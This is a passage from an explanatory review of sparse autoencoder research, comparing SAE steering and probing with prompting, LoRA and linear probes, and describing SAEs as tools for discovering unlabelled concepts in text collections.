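Selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71–80%, and selecting them by change in confidence at least doubled the scores. Wang and colleagues report that their method, selecting by change in confidence, beat the output score by 52.5% on average. The advantage calculated from the averages in the table is only about 30%, perhaps because the 52.5% is an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

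Some of the improvement over no selection may be an artefact. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some with only a few latents, and kept the subset that steered best. The best of many small subsets would usually beat the overall average even if the selection criterion were useless.

Selection also changes which concepts count towards the score. A latent that steers well towards rain doesn't help someone who wants a model to write about cake. The selected scores are therefore not directly comparable with AxBench scores for methods tested on every concept on the list.

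Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the most effective latents (τ = −0.069, indistinguishable from zero). However, they compared interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not with its steering score after selection. Suppose selection improves one SAE from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.36. The more interpretable SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 80% rather than 100%. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection.

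### Why a latent's firing pattern and its effect can differ

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a clear description can be a poor guide to steering. Deleting latent $i$ always changes the reconstruction along the same line, by $-z_i v_i$. But later layers combine this change with everything else in the prompt, so its effect on the output can vary between prompts.

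To measure the variation, Hoang and colleagues deleted the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. If $d^{(a)}$ is the direction of the change in context $a$, scaled to length one, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} d^{(a)}\cdot d^{(b)}$$

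This is close to 1 if deleting the latent always pushes the output the same way.

They distinguish value-like latents, which are tied to fixed information such as Paris being in France, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation such as copying. In one copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice in the prompt, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time. A latent that helps with copying must raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. If those were its only effects, their directions in the two prompts would be perpendicular and their agreement would be zero. A description of the latent as active during copying could be correct and earn an excellent interpretability score, but amplifying the latent would not make the same word more likely in every prompt.

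Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like latents by selecting those active on at least 90% of the examples in any of four tasks. Deleting nine of these latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18% on a task where the model matches trigger words to labels given in the prompt. Deleting nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average.

The effects of these latents on the output were rarely consistent, though. Across the tasks and three SAEs, the method could classify the effects of 80 of 239 latents. The effects were diffuse or spread over many directions in 74 of the 80, and they shared a single direction in only three.

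For value-like latents, Hoang and colleagues used the ones that RAVEL's mask selects for changing a city's country. Of those active in enough contexts, between 14% (in the ReLU SAE) and 36% (in the TopK SAE) had effects confined to a few directions. But only 25 of more than 10,000 latents had effects confined to a single direction.

The value-like group is probably too broad. RAVEL's mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they probably don't all concern which country a city is in. The experiments also covered only one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and deleting a latent is different from adding a large multiple of its direction. But the copying example doesn't depend on these details, and it shows why a latent can be interpretable and important to the model without being a useful way to control it.

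### SAEs against prompts and labelled examples

Wu and colleagues also compared SAEs with other ways of controlling a model. The prompting baseline adds an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's instruction. Most of the other methods learn from 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The simplest, difference in means, steers along the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

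AxBench also tests concept detection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
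| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting had a win rate of 94.5% against SAEs when ties count as half, while difference in means had a win rate of only 58.7% against them. The difference between ranking SAEs and testing them against alternatives matters most here. An SAE with twice the average steering score would come near the top of any ranking of SAEs, but its score of 0.33 would still be less than 40% of prompting's.

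Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions partly explain the poor results, because they tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but that is only as good as counting words, and it made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, so the gap between detecting a concept and steering with it isn't unique to SAEs.

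Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They used labelled data both to select latents and to describe them, and report that SAEs then come close to LoRA on AxBench. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, contrary to Wang and colleagues. If the AxBench result holds up, much of the SAEs' poor performance came from the choice of latents rather than from the dictionaries. But the method needs labels, so SAEs lose their main advantage over the other trained methods. LoRA itself scored well below prompting in Wu and colleagues' tests.

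### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Steering is a demanding test because its results depend on everything the later layers do. SAEs should be better suited to detecting a concept in the activations, and sparse probing scores suggest that they do this well. But researchers use those scores to compare SAEs with each other or with single activation channels, whereas a practitioner could train a probe on the whole activation.

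Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit noise. For most tests, they simulated a practitioner choosing the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, based on validation data. They then added probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents to the options and checked whether the chosen methods did better on the test data.

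With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change produced a meaningful average gain from SAEs. To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Noisy validation labels would make the practitioner's choice unreliable, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage.

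SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one of the eight tests of this kind, the task was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" was a good description of this latent on English text, but no one could have told from it that the latent would fail in French.

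SAEs with better reconstruction didn't clearly perform better at probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

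Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations when both used the maximum value over all the tokens in a text. Taking the maximum makes sense for SAE latents but works badly for raw activations, whose individual numbers have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues let only the SAE probes use all the tokens, those probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information across tokens, using learned weights.

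Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to real use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on types of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. The result isn't fully independent of Kantamneni and colleagues' finding, because the two groups share authors. The near-perfect linear probes also left little room for SAE probes to do better. But the SAE probes did worse on a task the team had chosen because it expected interpretable latents to generalise well.

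### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

In all of these comparisons, researchers know the concept in advance, so they can write a prompt for it or collect labelled examples. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks like these, where the concept is given. Other tasks require discovering the concept, such as finding out what biases a model's answers or which details in medical records predict a patient's health. An ordinary probe is little help with these tasks because it needs labels for a concept the researcher hasn't yet identified.

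Two of Kantamneni and colleagues' examples support this argument better than their conclusion suggests. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels, and those labels often turned out to be wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent separated the two fairly well but fired mostly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

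Kantamneni and colleagues count these cases against SAEs because they could later find the same problems with logistic regression. That shows an SAE wasn't necessary, but they noticed both problems through the SAE, whose latents already had descriptions or were easy to look up. Finding a flaw using a baseline is also easier once one knows the flaw is there.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, develops this use into a toolkit for exploring text collections. The SAE turns each document into a list of active latents, in effect labelling it from thousands of possible concepts. Suppose a latent for asking clarifying questions fires on 30% of one chatbot's replies and 12% of another's. A researcher who sorts latents by the difference in these rates will find this one near the top, even without having thought to look for clarifying questions.

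The toolkit's developers used such comparisons to find that xAI's Grok 4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. They also found trigger phrases that Tülu 3, an open model, had learned from its training data. The toolkit can also look for concepts that unexpectedly occur together, group documents by a chosen kind of property, and search for documents with a particular property.

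Researchers can also do these tasks without SAEs, by asking a language model to describe the differences between texts or by using ordinary embeddings to cluster and search them. The toolkit's developers report that SAEs found larger differences than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost, and identified biases more reliably. They also report that SAEs outperformed ordinary embeddings in searches for documents with a given property. This is the right kind of evidence for practical value because it compares SAEs with what people would otherwise use, but it comes from the developers themselves.

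SAEs may do better at comparing two collections of texts partly because each latent only has to fire on the texts that its description names. It doesn't need to have any particular effect on the model's output. Automated interpretability scores may therefore predict usefulness for this task better than for steering. Occasional misses also matter less, as long as they are equally common in both collections. But if a latent for clarifying questions didn't fire on questions in French, a chatbot with many French-speaking users would falsely appear to ask fewer of them.

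Searching so many latents also produces false discoveries. If two collections of texts were the same, testing 65,000 latents at the 1% level would still flag about 650. A researcher would need to check each promising difference on new texts. By then the researcher can name the concept, so a prompt or an ordinary probe may be the better tool.
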